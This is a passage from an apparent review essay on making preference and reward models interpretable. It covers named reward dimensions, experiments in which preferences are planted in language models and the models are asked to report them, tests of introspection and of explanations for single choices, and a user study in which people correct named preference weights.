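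The constitution supplied the dimensions and usually the sign of each weight, but not its size, just as "love" and "not into" didn't fix the length of θ in the film example. To get the sizes, Gaebler and colleagues asked three open models to rank answers in line with the constitution, then fitted weights to the rankings. For the model Gemma, the weight on sycophancy came out positive because its rankings had favored telling users what they want to hear, although the constitution discourages this. Because the dimension had a name, the researchers could see the mistake and reverse the weight.

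They also tested what the changed weights did to a chatbot. They trained it on the candidate answer with the highest reward for each prompt, then had it rate the same piece of writing after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy reduced the difference between the ratings, even for kinds of text left out of training. In a similar test, raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal arguments moved the models' answers politically to the right, including on new topics.

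These results are much better evidence that a name fits than a shift in reward scores is, because a separate procedure measured the named behaviour in a trained model. They also show that a name can be incomplete. Increasing the weight on helpfulness also made answers more harmful, since the prompts included harmful requests, and made some models' answers more liberal.

A fixed list of names can represent only what is on it. Gaebler and colleagues made use of this limit when they added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and passed them on. The rubric had an item for treating men and women differently but none for which gender benefited, so it transmitted little of the bias. The same limit would exclude a person's harmless but unusual taste.

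*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses only ten named concepts, including helpfulness, verbosity and readability. Its reward model predicts a score for each concept and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the prompt, so verbosity could matter for one question and not for another. GPT-4o supplies the concept labels by judging which of two answers is better on a given concept. To reduce the number of labels needed, the system requests those it estimates will be most informative.

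Requesting labels this way improved the concept scores faster than requesting them at random, but the accuracy of the predicted preferences stayed about the same. A reward model can therefore predict choices equally well with better or worse concept scores, so high held-out accuracy is little evidence that a column called "honesty" measures honesty.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, learn the parts of a reward model from choices and name them afterwards. The parts are several "experts", each with its own scoring weights, and a router decides from the prompt how much each expert counts. With ordinary training, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight. Wang and colleagues added penalties that encourage the router to use few experts for each prompt but all of them across prompts, and encourage the experts to judge differently from one another.

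They tested the result on questions from four areas: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They named each expert after the most common area among its top prompts, those where it had the most weight. With the penalties, 85% of an expert's top prompts came from its own area, compared with 61% without. The experts were 5.6 percentage points more accurate in their own areas than the average expert. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

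The name "cooking" identifies the topic an expert handles but not the kind of answer it favours, which could be short answers, scientific explanations or personal stories. Decoding with such names would produce sentences like "this user's choices resemble those of the cooking expert", which few people could confirm or correct. But the separate experts did help with encoding. After 50 choices reflecting a new preference, adjusting the router raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the model without the penalties.

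### Asking a model to describe activations

Each label covers one feature, but a user's preferences may be spread over many. General tools can now put a whole set of activations into words. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a language model to answer questions about activations recorded from another copy of the model. Activation oracles (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) extend this training to more kinds of questions. In principle, one could give such a tool a chatbot's activations from the middle of a conversation and ask what the user values.

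Apparently no one has published a test that has LatentQA, an activation oracle or one of their successors describe a user's preferences and then checks the description against that user's choices. The closest tests use invented people whose favourite food or sport a model has memorised. Those tests require reading out a stored statement, which is easier than describing weights that nobody has put into words.

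A test on users would also have to rule out the possibility that the tool is only picking up the user's own words. If the user has written "I'm on a tight budget", the activations will contain traces of that sentence, and a tool could report it even if the chatbot ignores it when making recommendations. To avoid this, a researcher could use a prompt that doesn't mention money, steer the chatbot towards budget options at several strengths, and see whether the tool's descriptions change accordingly.

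### From a name to an effect

A direction can fit its name when researchers probe for it but have no effect on the model's output when they use it. For example, Mamie and van den Bergh's crime direction passed a probe test but didn't change the ranking of films. The name can also depend on who wrote the example texts, as Eldagla and colleagues found for repetition. So it isn't enough to check a name against the texts that produced it.

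Even a clear change in the output may not show that a preference has changed. Bo and colleagues' score rises when an answer resembles reviews of expensive places, which could happen because the chatbot recommends different restaurants or because it describes the same ones more lavishly. A preference weight describes a trade-off, such as how much worse the food can be before someone who values luxury picks the cheaper place.

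To test whether a luxury direction changes a chatbot's preferences, one can have the steered chatbot choose between pairs of restaurants that differ in both luxury and food quality, then fit a preference vector to its choices. Suppose the weights on luxury and food are (0, 1) without steering. If steering towards luxury changes them to (1, 1), the direction does what its name suggests. If they stay at (0, 1), it has changed only the prose. If they become (1, 0.3), the chatbot also gives much less weight to food quality, which a user who moved the slider towards luxury didn't ask for.

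## Models asked to report preferences planted in them

A planted preference is a preference vector that experimenters choose and train into a language model through examples of choices. They then ask the model to state the vector, and because they know its weights, they can grade every number in the answer. They can't grade an Amazon customer's or a PRISM participant's answer this way, because that person's true preference vector is unknown.

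### Planting weights and asking for them

In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues planted 100 preference vectors in each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each vector belonged to a character who made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each character's options always differed on the same five attributes, and the vector consisted of a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

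Each character always chose the option with the higher linear utility. If Macbeth's weight on ceiling height was −60, he chose the condo with the lower ceiling whenever two condos were otherwise equal. The models were trained on 50 of each character's choices and were never given the weights.

The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The researchers fitted weights to these choices by logistic regression, because a model may not learn the planted vector exactly, and an accurate report should describe the weights it actually uses.

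In a separate conversation, the model saw two options and had to state how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving its choice. It therefore couldn't infer the weights from its own earlier answers. It couldn't guess them from common sense either, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. To confirm this, Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original models, which had not learned the planted preferences, the same questions.

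| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports with choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports with trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports with choices, after training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Same for native preferences, before training on self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Same for native preferences, after training on self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

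The trained models' reports clearly contain information about the planted weights, but a correlation of 0.54 means that they account for only about 29% of the variance in the fitted weights. Some of the shortfall comes from the fitting, because 50 choices don't determine five weights precisely, so even a perfect report would score below 1. Correlation also ignores scale. A report that halved every weight would get the same score, so the test can't show whether a model accurately reports how strong its preferences are overall.

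### Training on self-report

In a second round of training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They used the planted weights rather than the fitted ones as the correct answers. Where the two differ, common sense has probably influenced the choices, and they didn't want the models to improve just by learning to report common sense. The correlations rose to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, although the human figure averages each person's correlation and the models' figure pools all 500 weights.

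The native preferences in the table belong to 100 new characters, for whom the models had no example choices. If asked which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, a model has to rely on its own ideas about him. Training on the planted weights also made reports of these native preferences much more accurate, so the models learned something about reporting that applies beyond planted preferences.

It is less clear what they learned. Common sense presumably guides a model's choices for Jean Valjean and could guide its report as well, so a good match is weaker evidence of self-knowledge here than for random weights. The training may also have clarified the scale. A model that takes "how heavily" to mean importance might give noise a weight of +80 even though it avoids noise in its choices. Examples with negative weights would correct that misunderstanding without improving the model's knowledge of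 its preferences. A useful control would compare GPT-4o-mini's reports with GPT-4o's native choices. If those reports matched the choices as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the improvement would have little to do with self-knowledge.

Training of this kind can also overfit. *WaXup* (2026) trains an "introspector", an addition to a fine-tuned model's weights meant to make the model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. Without countermeasures, the introspector memorised its training models within 300 steps, and its performance on models it hadn't trained on peaked early and then declined. Adding artificial examples, made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, raised by 4.7 percentage points the share of hidden behaviours that these unfamiliar models described.

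### Choices learned before reports

OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can see how it produces a report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each layer while the original weights stay fixed. They measured faithfulness for each character and averaged the results.

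The largest model learned to choose in line with its planted weights long before it could report them accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights, but the faithfulness of its reports was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, the correlation was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83. Between the two checkpoints, the model saw more choices but got no training in reporting. If the checkpoints count training steps, it had seen about 320 choices per character by the first and 960 by the second.

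The smaller models also learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9, but their reports stayed poor. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report liking the attributes they chose against. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Before training, all but the smallest model had been somewhat faithful, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences changed the choices, but the reports began to reflect the new choices only in the largest model.

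The delay didn't recur in Gemma 4, Google's open model family. In each run, faithfulness either rose with the quality of the choices or stayed low. Of the 15 training configurations, only some with the 31-billion-parameter model produced both very good choices and faithful reports. The other runs with good choices had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. So the delay may be specific to Qwen3, but in both families a model can act on a preference that it can't state.

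### Where the preference is stored

Atkinson and colleagues hypothesize that a model can report a preference faithfully only if the preference is stored early enough for the model's existing mechanism for putting information into words to use it. Information passes through the layers in order, and this mechanism presumably occupies some of them. On this view, a preference that enters the computation after those layers can still affect the choice between "A" and "B", but the model can't express it as a set of weights.

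They first tested this by switching off the adapter in every layer of the 64-layer model before a chosen cut-off and measuring how much of the planted preference survived in the model's choices and reports. They repeated this for successive cut-offs, then did the same with the layers after the cut-off. In the faithful checkpoint, the preference disappeared at cut-offs five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one, so it was apparently stored earlier. This fits the hypothesis, and a faithful Gemma model also stored its preferences early. But the faithful Qwen3 checkpoint had also trained for longer, which could have caused the shift.

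A second experiment is more convincing because it deliberately changed where the preferences were stored. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and reports its preferences badly when every layer has an adapter. Atkinson and colleagues trained new adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the model to store the preferences in those layers. Its choices still correlated with the planted weights at 0.75 or higher, and its reports became much more faithful.

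This improvement could have come from training fewer weights, so they also trained adapters on only the later layers. Faithfulness was negative when the first 5, 10 or 15 layers had no adapters, and about zero when the first 20 or more had none. The location of the adapters therefore matters, not just their number.

In these experiments, the models had to answer immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing first, its faithfulness stayed fairly high even at the early checkpoints. That is compatible with the hypothesis, because whatever a model writes goes back in at the first layer. The model could work through a few imagined choices in words and then infer the weights from them. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers evaluated only one training run this way and don't describe what the reasoning contained.

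### Whether choices and reports share a cause

A report can be accurate without depending on what drives the choices. To look for a shared cause of reports and choices, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters on top of either the early or the late checkpoint, each for one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the late-checkpoint adapter reported faithfully.

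They then estimated how much each component of an adapter contributes to the choices and, separately, to the reports. To do this, they turned the adapter up gradually from off to full strength and attributed the resulting change in the output to the components. The attribution similarity is the cosine between the two lists of contributions. Suppose an adapter has three components, which contribute (3, 0, 1) to the reports. The similarity is 0.9 if they contribute (3, 1, 0) to the choices, and 0.3 if they contribute (0, 1, 3).

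The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models and at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly, using a method they call cross-task patching. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

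However, every faithful adapter in this comparison was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so any other difference between the checkpoints could have raised the similarity. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint. Characters with higher attribution similarity got more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. The scores of the faithful and unfaithful adapters also overlap, so the measure can't yet show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

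### A stored fact about Macbeth

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature on introspection, but doubt that it shows introspection. For them, an introspective report must draw on something that isn't available from the input alone, and the model must produce it from a representation of its own processing. The experiment's random weights and separate conversations largely satisfy the first condition. It is unclear whether the experiment meets the second, because training on Macbeth's choices could have added a fact to the model's memory, roughly "Macbeth likes low ceilings", separate from whatever drives the choices. The model could then give an accurate report by retrieving this fact, without examining how it decides.

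Plunkett and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility. Morris and Plunkett (2025) later named it "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, meaning that the training makes the report accurate by a route that doesn't pass through the state being reported. Singh and colleagues ran experiments on other claims, such as that models can detect a concept injected into their activations, but didn't test the objection on planted preferences.

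*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to produce certain arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answers. After training, the model gave the right label more often when asked "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never trained on such questions. The experiment allowed only the 50 possible labels as answers, so the model may just have repeated the label it had learned to produce, which would look the same as a correct report of its behaviour.

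The patching results answer part of the objection. If the choices and the reports relied on separate memories, patching the components most important for one should do little to restore the other. In the faithful models it restored a good deal, which makes a completely separate stored fact unlikely there. But a single memory of Macbeth's tastes could produce both the choices and the reports without the model representing its own processing, since the questions are about Macbeth and answering them wouldn't require any information about the model itself.

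For decoding, it is enough that a model's reports and recommendations share a cause. A user needs a sentence that depends on the same weights as the recommendations, so that changing those weights changes the sentence. A separately stored fact would not be enough, because it could go out of date. One could test for such a fact by training a faithful model on new choices that reverse Macbeth's taste in ceilings, then checking whether its reports change with the choices or still describe the old taste.

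### Naming the reason for a single choice

Users more often ask why a system made a particular choice than what its weights are. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied models' explanations of their choices without planting any preferences. They had four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other option on at least one.

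To find the attribute that drove a choice, they fitted weights to the model's choices on 400 training problems, then multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice, which may not be the one with the largest weight. For example, suppose the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy, which has a weight of 1, and two levels better on safety, which has a weight of 0.7. Safety is the driver because it contributes 1.4, while efficacy contributes 1.

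On new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the models named the fitted driver only 61.0% of the time. This naming rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy. In three of the four model families, more reasoning raised the rate in every theme. Ministral was the exception, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict.

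Some of the disagreement is harmless, because when two attributes contribute almost equally, either is a reasonable answer. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, models named a different attribute from the fitted driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. (For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the choice the model actually made.) The models also didn't name attributes at random. When one of the four was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, they named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

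The fitted driver could also be wrong, since the fitted weights mispredict about a fifth of the choices. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases in which the model had named one attribute and the fit had identified another, and removed each attribute separately. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models don't always repeat a choice when asked again. But the gap suggests that when the fit and the model's report disagree, the fit is usually the better guide to what mattered.

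### What planted weights leave out

The researchers designed the planted preferences as linear utilities over five attributes. Most of the people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' studies took shortcuts instead, and real tastes can have exceptions, such as wanting high ceilings only if the street is quiet. Researchers could plant such exceptions too and test whether the models can state them.

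The requests also supplied the names of the attributes, so the models only had to fill in five numbers. Someone decoding a user embedding has to work out which qualities the user cares about, choose words for them and decide what to leave out. Because Macbeth is fictional, these experiments also can't test whether a person would recognise their own preferences in the description.

With real people, even the true weights depend on how researchers measure the attributes. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them in a chatbot's answers with how they rated the answers. Participants who prioritised a quality favoured answers from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text. A researcher using only the computed measures could conclude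 that people don't know their own preferences. Experiments with planted preferences avoid this problem because ceiling height is a number in the prompt, and the same number determines Macbeth's choice.

The data also differ. Each character made dozens or hundreds of perfectly consistent choices, and his weights were random, so a description of the average buyer would have been useless. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each. Chen found stable differences in how much they valued certain features, especially length, but the data were too sparse to estimate individual weights well. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved it by 1.11 points.

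Finally, the models learned these preferences through changes to their own weights. Recommenders more often store a user's tastes in a separate vector or a record of past choices. For a model to report a user's preferences the way it reports Macbeth's, a company would have to train an adapter on that user's choices, and few users make enough choices for that.

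## A system that shows its inferences in words and lets people correct them

A system needs far fewer choices from each user if it doesn't have to learn its vocabulary from those choices. In *weights to words*, the method that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose, a language model first names about ten qualities that could matter to people choosing between, say, films. The system then only has to estimate a weight for each quality from a person's choices. It states its inferences in sentences such as "You love emotional depth", and the person can correct them, so the method includes both decoding and encoding.

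### From pairs of films to named directions

The system starts with the 100 film cards and their 4,096-number embeddings. It samples 100 pairs of films, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones. For each pair, it prompts Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to imagine a large and varied group of people choosing between the two films and to list five reasons for picking each, for a total of 1,000 reasons. Each reason must describe a general taste, such as a liking for slow-building tension. The prompt forbids naming the films or calling one better made, because such reasons wouldn't carry over to other pairs.

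Qwen3 then merges similar reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the most common ones into named dimensions. Each dimension is a single quality that a film can have more or less of, with a description of both ends. For emotional depth, *Meet the Spartans* is the low example and *The Color Purple* is the high one. For the experiments, Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the ten dimensions along which the films' embeddings varied most, including humour, suspense, historical authenticity and family-friendliness.

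Next, the system scores every film on every dimension. Qwen3 compares films two at a time for which has more of the quality, with about 30 comparisons per film. It judges each pair in both orders, and the system discards verdicts that change with the order. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the remaining verdicts into scores. The rule is the same as for preferences, but it is applied to judgments of which film is more emotional, for example, rather than which one somebody would rather watch.

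The last stage ties each name to the embedding. For each dimension, the system finds the direction v that minimises

Σ (s − v·φ)² + α‖v‖²

where the sum runs over the films, s is a film's score and φ its embedding. This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the length of v. Without the penalty, 100 scores could not determine 4,096 numbers. The ten directions, each rescaled to length 1, form the basis V. *What's In My Human Feedback?* works the other way round, naming its features only after finding them.

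Wojtowicz and colleagues compared each direction with one computed like a steering vector, by subtraction between the highest- and lowest-scoring options. The cosine similarities were 0.56 to 0.70 for films and 0.72 to 0.83 for moral dilemmas. But both directions depend on Qwen3's scores, so the comparison can't show whether Qwen3's use of "emotional depth" matches people's. The five practice trials before the main task could have tested this, because participants picked the film with more of a named quality and then learned whether the system agreed. The paper doesn't report how often it did. The practice also taught participants how the system used some of the words, which users of an ordinary recommender would have to guess.

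### One choice and its correction

For each pair of films, the system computes u = Vᵀδ, the difference between the chosen and the rejected film on each of the ten dimensions, and ignores everything else about the films. It then picks the three dimensions with the largest differences, relative to the largest difference possible on each, and describes each with one of five phrases: "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". The cutoffs between phrases divide the differences across all the pairs into fifths.

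The proposed phrase therefore reflects how much the films differ, not how strongly the viewer feels. A viewer who only slightly prefers a film with much more emotional depth will still see "You love emotional depth". In one version, the viewer can affirm or remove each sentence. In another, they can move it to any of the five levels.

Each phrase has a numerical value, the midpoint of its fifth, and a removed sentence counts as 0. The system averages these values for each dimension over all the occasions on which it displayed that dimension. It then stretches the resulting vector to the length of the weights fitted to the choices alone, and uses it as a prior θ̄. The final weights minimise

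−Σ log σ(θ·u) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

This is the usual fit to choices with a length penalty of strength λ, plus a pull of strength μ towards the person's feedback.

The film viewer from the opening example illustrates this. This version keeps only three dimensions and gives the five phrases the invented values −0.8, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.8. It uses the settings from the live film experiment, λ = 0.005 and μ = 1. The viewer has just chosen film A over film B.

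| | Action | Emotional depth | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A minus film B | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Weights from the choice alone | −2.54 | 2.18 | −1.81 |
| Proposed phrase | prefer to skip | love | aren't into |
| Viewer's correction | aren't into | love | like |
| Prior after stretching | −1.26 | 3.36 | 1.26 |
| Final weights | −1.32 | 3.40 | 1.21 |

The choice alone again makes the viewer look averse to humour. If two other films differ only by 0.5 in humour, the choice implies a probability of 0.29 that the viewer picks the funnier one. After the correction, the probability is 0.65.

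Unlike in the recommender that Mamie and van den Bergh examined, an edit in this system always affects the weights behind the predictions, because the sentences describe those weights. The final weights are also very close to the prior. At these settings, a single choice can hardly move them away from what the viewer said, although 20 choices together have more influence.

### How much the names leave out

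The ten dimensions can express only part of what distinguishes one film from another. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much by calculating the share of the variance in embedding differences that lies within the basis. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions that capture as much variance as possible, so it gives an upper limit on this share for any basis of the same size. The limits in the table follow from the ratios the paper reports. Independence is 1 if a dimension is uncorrelated with the others and close to 0 if the others make it redundant.

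| Domain | Named dimensions | Variance captured | Upper limit | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 26% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 31% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 6.2% | 43% | 0.54 |

Capturing 15% is less of a problem than it sounds, because embeddings also encode cast names and plot details, much of which may not affect what people want to watch. The result for chatbot answers is more worrying, because companies train reward models on people's choices between such answers. Some of the named dimensions overlap, such as practicality with actionability and conciseness with efficiency, and 15 of them capture only a seventh of what 15 unnamed directions could. The dimensions came from just 50 answers, and a few, such as sustainability, seem to reflect the particular topics of those answers. Wojtowicz and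 colleagues did not test this basis, or the one for wines, on people's choices.

### The two experiments

They did test the other two, in preregistered online experiments with 450 people for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. Each participant made 20 choices. For dilemmas, participants chose which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. For films, they answered "Which movie would you rather watch right now?"

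The experimenters randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group only made choices, the second could affirm or remove the system's sentences, and the third could select a different level for each sentence. For the first group, they compared weights on the named dimensions with weights on ten random directions. For the other two, they compared weights on the named dimensions with and without the participant's feedback.

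They tested three hypotheses. The first was that the fuller model would predict choices better than the simpler one, which they checked by predicting each of a participant's choices from the rest. The second was that people would prefer the fuller model's summary of their tastes. Each model's summary was a bar chart of named dimensions, and participants saw the two side by side. The third was that people would find the fuller model's predictions more accurate. Each participant rated one prediction from each model, on pairs chosen so that the models disagreed where possible.

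The table gives the fuller model's advantage in percentage points for accuracy and in points on a six-point scale for each of the two judgements people made. One accuracy figure uses the settings in use during the experiment, and the other uses settings that Wojtowicz and colleagues chose afterwards using data from some participants and tested on others.

| Group | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, live | Summary | Prediction |
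|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | +8.1 | +7.3 | (not tested) | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, select a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | +6.8 | +4.6 | (not tested) | +2.17 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, select a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

With tuned settings, every gain in accuracy was statistically significant except in the film group that could affirm or remove sentences. With the live settings, feedback produced a significant gain only in the dilemma group that could affirm or remove sentences. All the differences in people's judgements were significant.

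### What the named dimensions beat

The advantages of 8.1 and 6.8 points are over a weak baseline. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average only 0.24% of the variance in the embeddings, about a sixtieth of what the named directions capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues also drew the random directions only once for each domain and used them for every participant. An unlucky draw would have lowered the baseline for everyone, and the reported significance levels don't account for that possibility.

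PCA is a much fairer comparison. When Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the same fitting procedure on an equal number of principal components, the named dimensions predicted choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Restricting the model to named qualities therefore did not reduce accuracy, which is the most useful finding for anyone who wants readable preference vectors. But the 6.8 points on films aren't evidence that names help prediction, since the unnamed components did about as well there.

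The paper presents its comparison with random directions as showing an improvement over ordinary preference learning. But ordinary preference learning would fit all 4,096 weights with a penalty on the length of the weight vector, and the experiments don't include that. They also don't include a single set of weights for everybody. In Eldagla and colleagues' data on chatbot answers, shared weights did as well as personal ones, and something similar could be true of the dilemmas. One of the ten dimensions used for the dilemmas is moral integrity, which nearly everyone would favour when asked which action is more ethical. Predicting each participant's choices from another participant's weights would show how much of the accuracy depends on the weights being personal.

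The directions may not work for films outside the original 100. Each embedding contains far more numbers than there are films, so ridge regression with a weak penalty can reproduce Qwen3's scores for those 100 almost exactly, even if the direction means little for other films. Because participants chose among the same 100 films, part of the advantage of the named dimensions may come from Qwen3's judgements of those films. Someone adding new films would need to check that the directions still fit.

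### Feedback or a stronger penalty

The gains from feedback are harder to interpret, because feedback both adds information from the person and constrains the weights much more. In the live dilemma experiment, λ was 0.01 and μ was 2, so the total strength of the penalties was 0.01 without feedback and 2.01 with it.

The model without feedback was fitted with a very weak penalty on its weights, given that it had only 20 choices to learn from. If someone had made all 20 choices by flipping a coin, there would be an even chance that some set of ten weights fitted every one. Weights fitted that closely partly reflect noise, and a stronger penalty could improve them without any feedback from the person.

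Even a participant who accepts every sentence without reading it ends up with a prior. In the worked example, accepting all three proposals gives (−0.8, 0.8, −0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the difference between the two films. Over many choices, this prior is roughly the average difference between chosen and rejected films. The first step of an ordinary fit would move the weights in that direction, so the prior is a cautious estimate based on the same choices. Pulling the weights towards it could therefore raise accuracy even though the person has added no information.

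A simple control would recompute the accuracy as if every participant had affirmed every sentence. If the gain stayed the same, the corrections would have contributed nothing to it. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report this control, but they have released the data needed to run it.

The largest held-out gain, 4.5 points, is puzzling because it exceeds what they call its upper bound. That bound is the 2.5-point gain they found for the same group by trying many settings on the whole sample and picking the best. The held-out gain is probably higher because the whole-sample search kept λ at 0.01, whereas the held-out analysis could also vary λ and nearly always chose 0.001. A smaller λ leaves the model without feedback even less restrained and probably less accurate, which would widen the gap between the models. The tables give only differences in accuracy, so they don't show whether the model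 with feedback improved or the one without it got worse.

The paper also doesn't say whether the feedback from a left-out choice was left out with it. If it wasn't, the model had access to information about the choice it was supposed to predict, because the proposed sentences depend on which option the person chose, and affirming one reveals that choice. The system displayed three dimensions on each of 20 trials, so each dimension appeared about six times on average, and one of those six could be from the left-out trial. The near-zero gains on films at the live settings suggest that any such leak was small, since the prior had a strong influence at those settings.

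The best settings varied a lot. In the search over the whole sample, the best μ for affirming or removing sentences was 5 on dilemmas and 0.01 on films. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot study with about 50 people for each new domain. The table's live column is therefore the better guide to how a first deployment would perform, and the tuned column to how the system might perform after a pilot.

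### What participants could say

Participants did not write sentences of their own. The system combines ten dimension names with five phrases, so it can express 50 statements about a person, and it offers only three dimensions after each choice. A user cannot tell it "I'll watch anything with that actor" or "violence is fine if the cinematography is great." Language models parse text well, but the method uses this ability before any user arrives, when Qwen3 writes and condenses its own reasons. This keeps the meaning of the statements clear but does not solve the problem of encoding users' free text.

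Removing a sentence only sets the value to 0, so someone who loves humour can withdraw "You aren't into humour" but can't replace it with the opposite. Choosing a level allows that reversal and should therefore help more, but it did so only on films, where it gained 2.6 points while affirming and removing sentences lost 0.7. On dilemmas, affirming and removing gained 4.5 points and choosing a level gained 2.3. The groups consisted of different people, and nothing in the design explains why the order changed.

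The choice of vocabulary may matter as much as the format. Chen compared several kinds of statements from people who had rated chatbot answers. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their comments, even in comments on earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Their general priorities among qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict how much length mattered to them. For chatbot answers, a concrete request therefore seems to predict some choices better than a rating of a broad quality does. Qwen3's dimensions for that domain include conciseness, which is fairly concrete, but also authenticity and depth, which people could interpret in many ways.

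### Endorsement without better prediction

All four feedback groups preferred the summaries that used their feedback. The summaries they judged used the live settings, and at those settings three of the groups showed no clear gain in prediction accuracy. The clearest example is the film group that could affirm or remove sentences.

Politeness doesn't explain this well, because participants in the film and dilemma experiments compared two summaries in random positions, and a general readiness to agree would have helped both equally. People do accept descriptions of themselves too readily. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that participants were generally convinced by fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, whether these supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test.

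Flattery could contribute to the preference for summaries with feedback, but it is probably not the main cause. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people rated positive predictions about themselves as more valid and more personal than negative ones. A participant who reads "You downplay moral integrity" has a good reason to remove the sentence even if it is true, which would make the summary with feedback more flattering. This should matter more for moral dilemmas than for films, but the preference for summaries with feedback was about twice as strong for films.

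A likelier cause is that people recognised their own answers. Someone who has just selected "love" for emotional depth several times will naturally favour the chart that puts emotional depth near the top. People may also like a system more when they can adjust it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants preferred advice from an algorithm to equally accurate advice from a person in 66% of choices, and letting them adjust the advice raised that share by 7 percentage points. According to the paper's title, accuracy fell. In the film experiment, however, both summaries came from the system the participant had corrected, so participants who enjoyed being in control would prefer one for that reason only if they could see their corrections in it.

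The model without feedback may also have produced poor summaries because the penalty on its weights was so weak. A third summary, based on the same choices with a stronger penalty but no feedback, would show how much of the preference depends on the corrections.

Feedback may also describe what people would like to want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found that people chose articles matched to their ideals less often than ones matched to their actual wants, by 40% to 52%, but rated those recommendations as more helpful. People would likewise approve of a summary of their film tastes that reflected their ideals, even if it did little to predict what they want to watch right now.

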